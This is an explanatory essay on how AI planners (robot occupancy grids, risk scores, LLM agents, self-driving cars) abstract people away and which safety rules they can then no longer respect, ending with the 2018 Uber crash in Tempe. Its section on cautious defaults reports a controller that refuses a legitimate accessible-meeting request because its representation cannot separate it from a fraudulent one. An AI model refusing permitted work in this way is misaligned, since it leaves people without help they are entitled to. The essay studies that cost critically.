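# Safety properties lost when AI agents act on abstract representations of people

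## Occupancy grids, risk scores and text records: how people appear to a planner

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response, such as a delivery robot or a program that reads email and books appointments. The planner is the part of the system that chooses the actions. It works from a representation, which is the data about a situation that the system's decisions depend on. The robot's representation might be a floor plan with some squares blocked out, and the booking program's might be a few pages of text. Camera footage that is archived and never affects a decision is not part of the representation.

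An abstraction maps full situations to representations that leave some features out. Designers mostly choose abstractions for practical reasons, but the choice also limits which safety properties a system can respect. A safety property requires that some specified bad thing never happens, for example that a robot never runs into anyone. A floor plan may be enough for that property, because it concerns only where people are. A rule about frail people, or about people who have not agreed to something, needs facts that a floor plan does not contain. Two situations that call for different treatment may then have the same representation, which engineers call aliasing.

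Suppose Maria is seventy-one, walks with a stick after a hip operation, and looks after her grandson on weekdays. In one week, she crosses a hospital corridor where a delivery robot is working, a neighbour phones the county about her grandson, and she emails a clinic that uses an AI system to handle appointments. The robot, the county's system and the clinic's system each have some data that represents her.

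### The corridor: occupied cells

Occupancy grids come from Hans Moravec's robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which was trying in the early 1980s to navigate with cheap sonar sensors developed for Polaroid cameras. The sonar beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo gave the distance to an obstacle but only a vague direction. The group divided the floor into a grid and combined overlapping echoes from different positions to build up evidence for or against an obstacle in each cell. This reduced the uncertainty left by any single echo. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* describes this approach as one that "mapped locations rather than objects".

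Elfes (2013), in *Occupancy Grids*, a paper that dates from around 1990, set out the mathematics. Every cell is either occupied or empty, and the grid stores the probability p that it is occupied. At the start p is 0.5, which stands for complete ignorance. Each sensor reading then changes p by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Software usually stores the log-odds instead of p itself:

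L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The advantage is that independent pieces of evidence can be added. A cell with probability 0.5 has L = 0. A reading that alone indicates a probability of 0.7 adds ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Two such readings give 1.69, or a probability of about 0.84, and a third would raise it to 0.93. A reading that indicates 0.3 subtracts 0.85. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) still describes this method as the default in widely used open-source mapping systems, and attributes this to its needing only one stored number per cell and one addition per update.

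Many robots navigate with a cost map, a descendant of the occupancy grid. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes the version in Nav2, the navigation package of the open-source Robot Operating System 2. Its cells typically measure five centimetres by five, and each holds a whole number from 0 to 255, where 254 means an obstacle and 255 means unknown. Laser scanners are now accurate enough that the standard obstacle layer does not calculate probabilities. It marks the cell where a beam ends as occupied and the cells along the beam as free. Readings from noisier sensors such as sonar still go through a probabilistic calculation.

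Next, the software widens each obstacle by a safety margin. Cells within the robot's own radius of the obstacle become impassable, and beyond that the cost falls away exponentially:

cost = 253 × e^(−k(d − r))

In this formula, d is the distance to the obstacle, r is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline, and k sets how steeply the cost falls. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* gives defaults of 10 for k and 0.55 metres for how far the cost extends from the obstacle. With k at 10, the cost is about 93 ten centimetres outside the impassable zone and about 34 at twenty centimetres.

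Finally, a search algorithm looks for the route with the lowest total cost. In one of the Nav2 planners that Macenski and colleagues describe, a step of length d adds d × (1 + w × cell cost / maximum cell cost) to the total, where the operator sets the weight w. If w is 2, crossing a cell at half the maximum cost adds as much as crossing two cells of open floor, so the robot goes around it if the detour is short enough.

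If Maria is half a metre across, she spans about ten cells, with a band of falling cost around them. A laundry trolley of the same outline produces the same numbers, so the robot will go round both by the same margin. A contributor to ROS Answers, a help forum for the Robot Operating System, explained that a robot with the default cost maps registers only that "something" is at a location. Avalos Conchas (2025), in *Socially Aware Planning for Indoor Navigation*, likewise found that existing navigation software for the system typically treats people as simple obstacles.

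### The county office: a number from 1 to 20

A risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something. Usually, a statistical model fitted to earlier cases produces the estimate from recorded features such as age or past contacts with an agency. The estimate then falls into a band, and a band above some threshold triggers an action.

The Public Safety Assessment, which some American courts use for people awaiting trial, has public scoring rules. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* says that it measures nine factors to estimate the likelihood of three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) explains that each factor adds points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome. The totals for missed court dates and new arrests are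 then converted to scales from 1 to 6. The factors include a missed court date in the past two years, but not the reason the person missed it.

Maria's case would go through a different system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used since 2016 in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, call screeners must decide whether to send an investigator. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes how the software uses hundreds of data elements for each person involved in the allegation to produce a single score from 1 to 20, which estimates the chance that the child will later have to leave the home. Maria affects the score only through what the county's databases already hold about her. The weekday care she gives the boy counts only if an office has recorded it in a form the model uses.

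Places differ in how firmly a score controls the outcome. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research stresses that the court assessment recommends neither release nor detention; local officials write a table that links scores to conditions, and a judge decides. In Allegheny, the highest scores are labeled "mandatory screen-in", but Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the label sets a default that staff could override, and that they followed it in 61 percent of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. Screeners and supervisors also had the caller's account and could act on it, so the score was not their only representation of the people involved.

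### The clinic: text in a context

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM with access to tools such as email, a browser or a database. At each step, software gives the model a context, which is text that includes the operator's instructions, the user's request, documents and the results of earlier actions. The model then generates a continuation. If the continuation contains a tool call, which is a structured request with named fields, the software carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

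The model may have learned a good deal about hip operations in training, but its only information about Maria, a private person, is what the context contains. In her email, she asks for a morning appointment, says she cannot manage stairs, and asks that nobody phone her daughter. While the email is in the context, all of that can influence what the agent does. The call to the booking system may have fields only for name, date and time, in which case it omits the stairs and the request about her daughter. If the job runs long, the software may replace older messages with a summary that represents Maria with a line such as "moved to Thursday, 9:30". Later steps depend on that line unless the agent reopens the email.

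Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to Nav2*, measured a similar narrowing from sentences to fields in a system for warehouse robots. An operator types an instruction, and an LLM converts it into a short structured policy. The policy format has two object classes, people and forklifts, and represents a person as a class with an avoidance radius of 0.1 to 10 metres. When the robot's camera detects a person, the software gives the grid cells within that radius the obstacle cost of 254.

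The team tested four models on 150 English commands each. Automatic checks rejected malformed and contradictory policies, but 40 wrong ones got through. Six of these had dropped a zone that the robot was supposed to avoid or a rule about keeping away from people. Six out of 600 attempts is a low rate, though the researchers wrote the commands themselves. A policy with a missing rule can still be well formed, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect every requirement that the conversion left out.

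### Why some abstraction is unavoidable

Grid maps leave out information partly to keep computation manageable. Elfes notes that a map of m by m cells has 2^(m²) possible configurations. Even a ten-by-ten map has about 10^30, far too many to weigh one by one. He therefore estimated each cell separately, which leaves only a hundred numbers to update. Macenski and colleagues concede that a flat cost grid discards a great deal of potentially useful information, but defend it because it makes fast planning possible and has solved many practical problems.

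The available data also limit how a planner can represent people. A laser scanner does not measure the state of a person's hip, and a risk score can use only what somebody recorded. Even with detailed records, twenty yes-or-no facts about a person allow more than a million combinations, so an agency would have few or no past cases for most of them. Any estimate therefore has to pool people who differ in some respects.

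Other data is missing for privacy reasons. It could be collected, but people have grounds for not wanting it collected or passed on. Macenski and colleagues mention a map layer that can switch off a robot's camera feed to a remote control room in places such as bathrooms, where watching would be illegal or unethical. A corridor robot that worked out the medical condition of everyone it passed could give Maria more room, but it would also compile health data on strangers.

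Switching from grids to words does not remove the problem. The philosopher O'Neill (1989) observes in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* that all uses of language abstract to some degree, and that even the most detailed description leaves something undetermined.

### Leaving out and making up

O'Neill distinguished abstraction, which only leaves something out of a representation, from idealisation, which adds something false. People often confuse the two. Reasoning that abstracts from a feature makes no claim that depends on whether the feature is present, while reasoning that idealises assumes the feature is present and goes wrong where it is absent. A sign that reads "Station 1 km" abstracts from who is walking, so it is as true for Maria as for a runner. A sign that reads "Station 12 minutes" assumes a walking speed of five kilometres an hour, which is false for Maria, and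 she misses her train.

O'Neill was writing about theories of justice, some of which assume that people have powers of calculation no human being has. She argued that idealisation that passes for abstraction covertly excludes people who do not fit the ideal, and then makes them look defective.

*Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason* (Hope, 2016) reports Holly Lawford-Smith's objection to the distinction between abstraction and idealisation, which is that setting a feature aside can always be redescribed as asserting its absence. Hope replies that this is contrary to what O'Neill wrote, and he seems right about O'Neill. The objection is stronger for software, because a program has to handle missing data somehow. Nav2 keeps a separate value for unknown cells, so it need not treat them as empty floor. By contrast, the sonar map in *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields*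 (2012) is missing several walls because the method took readings with no direct echo as a sign of free space. The same paper calls the assumption that cells are independent "clearly incorrect", since an occupied cell makes its neighbours more likely to be occupied. An occupancy grid therefore abstracts by leaving out what an obstacle is, and idealises by assuming something false about how obstacles are shaped.

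### Beyond the plain grid

By 2026 many robots and all the leading driverless cars use more than occupied cells. A common method is to detect people with a camera and add them to the cost map as a separate layer. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), a neural network predicts where people will walk over the next 2.4 seconds, and the cells along the likely paths get higher values. In *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the robot tracks the position and velocity of each detected object. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then gives the relevant objects a social score from 1 to 5 for how much caution they call for, or −1 for a person whose path is worth following. In six runs along a crowded campus corridor, this robot needed no human intervention, whereas a planner that used only obstacle positions needed two interventions. The model may detect a good deal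 about Maria from the images, including the stick, but it mainly adds just that one score to the cost map, attached to her position and velocity.

Driverless cars depend more on learned representations. In early systems, programmers decided which facts to store about each object, such as a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a newer design in which one network produces both recognisable objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. A vision-language model helps interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Understanding AI suggests that the numbers for a pedestrian might encode the position of the head, arms and legs, which is far more detail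 than a block of cells holds. They are still an abstraction, and training on driving decisions determines which information they keep. An engineer could see that frailty was missing from an older system's list of stored facts, but would have to test a learned embedding to find out whether it distinguishes Maria from a brisker walker.

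## Why a planner cannot respect a difference it does not represent

If that test shows that Maria and the brisker walker produce the same numbers, the planner has no basis for treating them differently, however well it reasons. Whether this matters depends on which rules the robot must follow, because it can follow only some rules without telling the two apart.

### The argument step by step

1. A planner's choice depends only on its representation. This is true by definition, and the representation includes anything in memory that affects the choice.
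2. If two situations have the same representation, the planner does the same thing in both. If it chooses at random, it draws from the same lottery in both, with the same probability for each action.
3. A rule may allow different actions in the two situations.
4. If no action is allowed in both, every action the planner could take breaks the rule in at least one of them.

Suppose the hospital has two rules for narrow passages. The robot must stand still near an unsteady person, but it must pull into the nearest alcove at once when a nurse is running to an emergency. An occupancy grid without velocities shows the same block of cells for Maria and for the nurse, so the robot must choose between the two actions with the same odds for both. If it stands still 90 percent of the time, it does the wrong thing in 10 percent of its meetings with Maria and 90 percent of its meetings with the nurse.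 Changing the odds cannot bring the sum of these two error rates below 100 percent, because each action is wrong for one of them.

A planner cannot distinguish two identical inputs, even with a faster computer or a longer planning horizon. A more capable planner may well extract more from a rich input, such as a camera image in which Maria's stick is visible.

The same reasoning is familiar in the study of distributed systems, where many computers act on partial information. If a fact must hold whenever an agent acts, the agent must know that fact when it acts. Moses (2016) calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*. In this technical sense, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation where the agent would have the same information, so even a ten-line program can know things. The principle holds because if an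 agent acts without knowing the fact, there is a possible situation where it has the same information but the fact is false, and it can act there too. Moses points out that the principle applies even to specifications that never mention knowledge. For example, if a legal system must jail only the guilty, its judges have to know who is guilty.

Comparing situations two at a time can miss a conflict. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) study a controller that decides whether a language model should help with a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. In their example, three requests have the same representation. The acceptable responses are clarification or help for the first, clarification or refusal for the second, and refusal or help for the third. Any two requests share an acceptable response, but no response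 is acceptable for all three. If the controller chooses at random, its best option is to give each response a probability of one third, which makes it wrong a third of the time on every request. Li and Shen also prove that with m possible responses, any conflict contains a conflict among at most m situations. Checking pairs is therefore enough for a robot that can only wait or go.

### The cautious default

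Often some action is allowed in both situations. If the only rule is never to pass an unsteady person at speed, the robot can wait for everybody. A planner follows a cautious default when it always takes an action that would be acceptable in all the cases it cannot tell apart. The planner then obeys the rule, but this partly burdens people the rule was never about.

Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so its specification requires it to turn her away.

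Li and Shen put a figure on this kind of cost. Their controller received the governing policy and two on/off features taken from the internal activations of a small language model. Two requests under the same policy produced the same features. One was for an acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other was for fabricated supporting documents. Human raters scored each possible response, and the researchers converted the ratings into losses from 0 (best) to 1:

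| Request | Ask for clarification | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

A controller that could tell the requests apart would help with the meeting and refuse the fabrication, for an average loss of 0.05. A controller that must respond to both in the same way does best by refusing both, for an average loss of 0.3125, so the person who wanted an accessible meeting gets no help.

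The researchers chose this pair as an illustration after looking at the data. The average penalty for the missing information was smaller, at about 0.11 across 96 requests from policy areas they had not used to fit the features. It was about 0.035 in an earlier sample of 80 requests, which included areas used for fitting.

Some defaults also gather information. A robot that stops and asks whether the person needs more room may get an answer, which becomes part of its representation. But asking takes time, and in the nurse's case any delay breaks the rule.

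### The price of caution in a corridor

Suppose a robot passes 1,000 people, of whom 50 are unsteady. A fast pass makes an unsteady person fall 2 percent of the time and harms nobody else. The robot can instead wait ten seconds for the person to go by.

| Policy | Expected falls | Seconds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Always pass fast | 1 | 0 |
| Always wait | 0 | 10,000 |
| Wait only for unsteady people, with perfect knowledge | 0 | 500 |
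| Wait when a detector flags someone | 0.1 | 1,400 |

The detector in the last row has a sensitivity of 90 percent, so it flags 45 of the 50 unsteady people. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 950, or 95 people. The robot therefore waits 140 times, and the five unsteady people the detector misses have an average of 0.1 falls in total.

Without a detector, the robot could still reduce falls by waiting at random. To get down to 0.1 falls, it would have to wait for 90 percent of the people it met, which takes 9,000 seconds. With the detector, it gets the same result in 1,400 seconds, so the extra information saves 7,600 seconds. The detector also does better than waiting for half the people at random, which causes 0.5 falls and takes 5,000 seconds. Better information can therefore reduce both falls and waiting time. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan have proved a related theorem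 about efficiency and equity in simplified scores.

Even with the detector, the robot does not follow an absolute rule, because it still passes five unsteady people at speed. To protect them too, it would have to wait for all 860 people the detector did not flag. That would add 8,600 seconds of waiting to prevent a tenth of a fall, or about 24 hours per fall prevented, compared with about 26 minutes for the waits the detector triggers. A hospital might reasonably reject that delay if the robot is carrying blood samples, but its rule would then limit risk rather than forbid fast passes.

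### Which safety properties survive abstraction

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, credit the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with first describing safety properties and their counterpart, liveness properties, in 1977. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot delivers its parcel.

Alpern and Schneider's definitions treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a point of no return:

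if σ is not in P, then for some i, every continuation of the first i states of σ is also not in P.

Avoiding collisions is a safety property, because nothing the robot does later can undo a collision. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning of a run. For example, a parcel could still arrive, however late it is. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

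This explains why caution is always a tempting way to achieve safety. As the software newsletter Computer Things observes, a system that just sits there satisfies all safety properties, because it never does anything bad, but it never does anything good either. (The hospital's rule about nurses is an exception, since there the bad thing is the robot's failure to move.)

An abstraction can preserve a safety property by over-approximation, where the simplified model includes everything the real system could do and perhaps some things it could not. If no run of the simplified model contains a collision, no real run does. Saribatur and Eiter (2018), in *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies*, developed such a method for logic programs, using the example of a robot that searches an unknown grid for a missing person. The method merges values, such as neighbouring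 positions, or omits terms. Every original behaviour has a counterpart in the simplified program, but the program may also contain failures that could never occur in reality, so an engineer has to check whether each one is real.

An occupancy grid preserves "never collide" in the same way, as long as its only errors are marking free space as occupied. If every occupied space is marked, a route through the free cells cannot hit anything. The safety margin around each obstacle adds protection, though too large a margin may leave the robot with no route, so that it fails to deliver but does not crash. Marking occupied space as free is dangerous, and the sonar map with missing walls had this defect. Methods for planning under uncertainty are pessimistic in the same way. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026), if a cluster of merged states contains even one unsafe state, the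 worst-case value of the whole cluster is zero.

Like "never collide", "never pass an unsteady person at speed" is a safety property, because the robot breaks it at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can undo that. Marking extra cells as occupied does not enforce this rule, because the grid cannot express it. Shields, components that block an agent's unsafe actions, have a similar limit. The proofs in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use labels preserved by an abstraction to extend a guarantee from that abstraction to the full system. If "unsteady" is not one of those labels, no such guarantee can include a rule about unsteady people.

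Suppose a robot must never move fast while close to an unsteady person, and its designers omit the term "unsteady". They could shorten the constraint so that the robot must never move fast close to any person, which is the cautious default, or they could delete it. Saribatur and Eiter's method deletes constraints that mention an omitted term, because a shortened constraint would rule out behaviour that the original program allows, and the simplified program would no longer be an over-approximation. Deletion is the right choice for checking whether a search strategy can fail. In a robot's rulebook, however, it would leave Maria unprotected, and a proof that the robot obeys all the remaining rules would still succeed.

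### Merging situations that earn the same reward

Designers do not always choose by hand which features to leave out. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The standard model, a Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Real problems have too many states, so researchers look for states that an agent can safely merge.

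Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier proposals together under five criteria. The same researchers summarise them in a companion paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Roughly, from the strictest to the loosest, they allow an agent to merge two states if the states agree on

- the reward and the next-step probabilities for every action;
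- the long-run reward of every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards;
- the long-run reward of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards;
- the best action and its long-run reward;
- the best action alone.

Under all of these criteria except the last, an agent that plans with the merged states will find a policy that is also optimal in the original problem. The last criterion, which requires only that the states share a best action, can fail because one state may be better to be in than the other, and a planner that merges them then misjudges whether each is worth reaching. In a small grid world that Walsh and colleagues describe, this criterion keeps only the agent's horizontal position, and standard planning then gives a suboptimal policy.

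"Optimal" here means that the agent collects the most reward. Suppose the robot gains points for deliveries and loses points for delays and collisions. If a fast pass startles Maria and she falls after the robot has gone by, her fall changes neither the robot's score nor anything it will encounter later. The reward and dynamics are then the same for Maria and the brisk walker, so even the strictest criterion allows the robot to merge them. The criterion works as intended, but the reward function omits falls. If she fell across the robot's path, her unsteadiness would count, but only as a source of delay.

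One correction is to deduct points for falls, say 100 each. A fast pass beside Maria then loses 2 points on average, so the strict criteria require the robot to distinguish her from the walker, but this does not restore an absolute rule. As *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) explains, if an agent uses rewards only to estimate its expected total, an exact merging need only preserve the average reward. A 2 percent chance of losing 100 points has the same average as a certain loss of 2 points, so the robot may treat a possible fall and a short delay as the same if nothing else distinguishes them.

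Practical methods are often looser still. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes exact preservation of reward and dynamics as often too restrictive for practical applications. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies methods that merge states that are merely similar. With a tolerance of more than 2 points, such a method could again put Maria and the walker in the same state. A bound on the reward lost through merging would give little information about who bears that loss.

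*Topology-Aware State Abstraction with Tangle Cores for Markov Decision Processes* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) reports that the dominant formal approach is still to merge states with similar rewards and similar next-state behaviour. It proposes grouping states by how they connect instead, so that a doorway can belong to two rooms. This method would separate Maria from the walker only if her unsteadiness changed where the robot could go.

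### Thinking further ahead does not help

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) compares a planner that looks too few steps ahead with one that draws too few distinctions. Its worked example is a social network with five accounts: two extremists, two moderates, and a connector who links the two sides. A moderator can sanction any of the accounts at the start. A sanction immediately makes an account less polarised, but it also causes resentment, which spreads through the network and fades slowly. The score penalises polarised views and disagreement, so it is always negative, and closer to zero is better.

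| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because that quickly cuts the extremists off from the moderates. The connector's resentment later reaches everybody, and the long-run score is about 0.32 lower than it could have been. Kanwal and colleagues call this shortfall regret, and it disappears when the moderator looks ten steps ahead.

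The model then merges the two extremists and the connector into one unit. A planner in this model must treat merged entities identically, so it can no longer sanction the extremists alone. Its best remaining option is to sanction all three, which leaves a regret of about 0.32 however far ahead it looks. Making the connector a separate unit removes this regret, even if the two extremists stay merged, because the planner can again sanction only the extremists.

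The size of the regret depends on parameters that the researchers chose, and identical treatment is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The merged representation is still useful. Doing nothing scores −1.348, so sanctioning all three accounts achieves a little over half of the possible improvement. The example is useful because the planner has the right values and the right model of how people will react, yet still cannot act on the difference between the connector and the extremists.

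### Putting people into the state

If a planner needs a fact about people, designers can add it to the representation. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, uses the example of a simulated robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. If nobody else is around, the state needs to contain only the robot's position. But there may be people on the bridge whom the robot could push off, or people in the water who will drown unless it rescues them. A reward for treating these people well has to depend on what is happening to them, so Dargasz argues that the state must explicitly include their statuses. A person's status could consist of a position and the time left before drowning.

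Her design combines reward with a reasoning module, which derives facts from the statuses, such as "someone is drowning", and applies default rules that hold unless a higher-priority rule overrides them. One rule gives the robot a duty to rescue if someone is drowning, and another gives it a duty not to push if someone is on the bridge. When the robot makes a mistake, a "moral judge" tells it which reason it should have acted on, and the robot adds a rule or changes the priorities. The judge could be a group of people affected by the system, though in the prototype it was a simple program. In simulations, the robot learned its duties from this feedback and acted on them.

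With this proposal, the problem becomes choosing which statuses to represent. Dargasz acknowledges that her simulation represents everybody as a person with no individual attributes that might matter morally, and that this is generally unrealistic. She suggests adding classes, such as humans and animals, so that the robot could learn to rescue humans first. Feedback cannot make up for a missing class. If the judge wants the robot to wait for Maria but not for the brisk walker, and both appear only as "a person on the bridge", the robot receives contradictory corrections for what it represents as the same situation.

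### Never sensed, discarded, or unused

A planner may fail to act on a feature for three different reasons.

**Never sensed.** The system has no measurement of the feature, as with Maria's balance and the robot's laser scanner.

A system can sense a feature but discard it before making a decision, as happened with Maria's remark about stairs at the clinic. Something similar can happen in a vehicle. In 2023, a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian although her legs were visible to one of its cameras.

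A representation can keep a feature that the planner does not act on. Dargasz describes a robot that detects a drowning person but continues its delivery, because it has not yet learned that someone drowning is a reason to attempt a rescue.

Each of these failures has a different remedy. If the system never sensed a feature, it needs a new sensor or has to ask the person. If it discarded the feature, the form, summary or map has to change. If the planner has the feature but doesn't use it, it needs new rules or better training. Adding sensors to a robot that already ignores what it detects would collect more data about the people around it without fixing the problem.

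Li and Shen offer a way to measure part of this. They compare a controller's average loss with the lowest loss that a controller with full information could achieve, and they divide the excess into three parts:

excess loss = information gap + accessibility gap + fitting gap

The information gap is the loss that remains even with the best possible rule based on the controller's input. The accessibility gap is the loss added by allowing only certain kinds of rule, such as simple weighted sums. The fitting gap is the loss added when training does not find the best rule of the allowed kind.

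Suppose the hospital in the corridor example considers one fall as bad as 20,000 seconds of waiting. For every 1,000 people, a robot with perfect knowledge loses 500 seconds. A robot with a plain grid does best by waiting for everybody, which loses 10,000 seconds, so the information gap is 9,500 seconds. A robot that always passes fast loses the equivalent of 20,000 seconds. Better rules or training could reduce that loss to 10,000, but only better information could save the further 9,500.

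The information gap does not show whether a feature was never sensed or was discarded later, because it is missing from the planner's input either way. An engineer has to trace the data back to the sensors to find out. Li and Shen point out that a program trained to predict the feature from the representation may fail because it is too simple or poorly trained, so its failure does not prove that the information is missing.

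### Can correlated features restore what was lost?

The argument applies only to situations that have the same representation in full, including speed, location and memory. A planner with no field for unsteadiness may still have information about it. Unsteady people tend to walk slowly, and there are more of them near the physiotherapy department, so a planner that stores speeds and locations could work out who is probably unsteady.

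Sometimes a planner's surroundings supply a distinction that its representation leaves out. Moses stresses that what an agent knows depends on the rules the other agents follow. In his example, several computers in a row each hold a number, and the last one must print the largest. If each computer passes along the larger of its own number and the one it received, the last computer needs only one message. Similarly, if a hospital reliably keeps patients out of a service corridor, a robot there can treat every moving obstacle as a member of staff, even though its grid doesn't distinguish staff from patients.

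Most correlations are weaker, and a planner that uses them resembles the detector in the corridor example. With one fall counted as equal to 20,000 seconds, the detector reduces the information gap from 9,500 to 2,900. But Maria may be walking at a normal speed on a good day, in a corridor far from physiotherapy. If her correlated features match those of a steady walker, the original argument applies to the two of them again. Li and Shen prove that extra input never widens the information gap for the best possible controller, but it may not close the gap. In their tests, the gap remained even after the controller received the full text of the governing policy.

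Correlations can also change without any change to the software. If the hospital moves the physiotherapy department to another floor, a robot that relied on location will wait for steady people in the old corridor and hurry past unsteady people in the new one.

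## Presence and intent: people as occupied space with a predicted path

To avoid hitting people, a car or robot has to plan around where they will be when it arrives. A map of the space they occupy now would be enough only if nobody moved.

A motion planner may represent that something is there, that it is a person, and where the person is trying to go. Intent here means only a predicted goal, such as the far kerb. The software uses this goal to predict the person's path as a series of future positions, then checks whether that path crosses the vehicle's.

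A planner could ignore intent and treat everywhere a person might reach as occupied. Suppose a car at 25 mph needs 1.6 seconds to stop. In that time, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.2 metres, and someone running at 4 metres per second covers 6.4 metres. The car would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. A car that predicts intent can drive normally past people who are going to stay on the pavement, but it relies on the prediction being right. In two well-documented crashes, the software failed to keep track of much simpler facts than intent.

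### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian classed as a vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data.

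According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted movement by first classifying each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then assigned the object a goal based on its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to generate possible paths.

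When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's history. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could still predict their paths from their measured speed, but only while it kept classing them as pedestrians.

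The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The table lists the main changes in the NTSB timeline. All the classifications after the first came from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
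| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away, but for the next four seconds the software did not predict that she would enter the car's lane. Each time it had kept her in one class long enough to build up a history, it reclassified her and lost that history.

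A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have given the car time to stop, but at that moment the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a stop from 45 mph takes roughly 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds.

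At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer to the right of what it treated as a stationary object. The woman was walking from the car's left to its right, so this plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in its path and the car could no longer steer around her.

The prediction was now correct, but the car still did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the crash altogether. By then it was too late to prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. This last failure was in the rules for using the representation, so a better representation at that point would not have helped.

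### The goals that Uber's software made up

The software left out much about the woman, but it also added false information, which O'Neill calls idealisation. Its predicted path for her along the left lane implied that she was travelling with the traffic.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that objects classified as "other" had no goal because Uber's software had not identified them and so could not predict which way they would go. The software assumed that they would stay where they were, although the uncertainty was a good reason to consider several possible directions. It replaced missing information with a false assumption, as happened in the sonar map that lost its walls.

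Avoiding her did not require the planner to classify her as a person. A few successive positions would have shown something crossing the road at walking pace. Classification is useful, because a car should brake for a child and not for a plastic bag, but Uber's design discarded more basic information about an object's movement when its class was uncertain.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have classed the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and because the new version contained several other changes, the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions.

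Uber's test drivers told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing roads between crosswalks, and their training covered this. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The assumption about crosswalks thus stayed in the software even though staff had good evidence against it.

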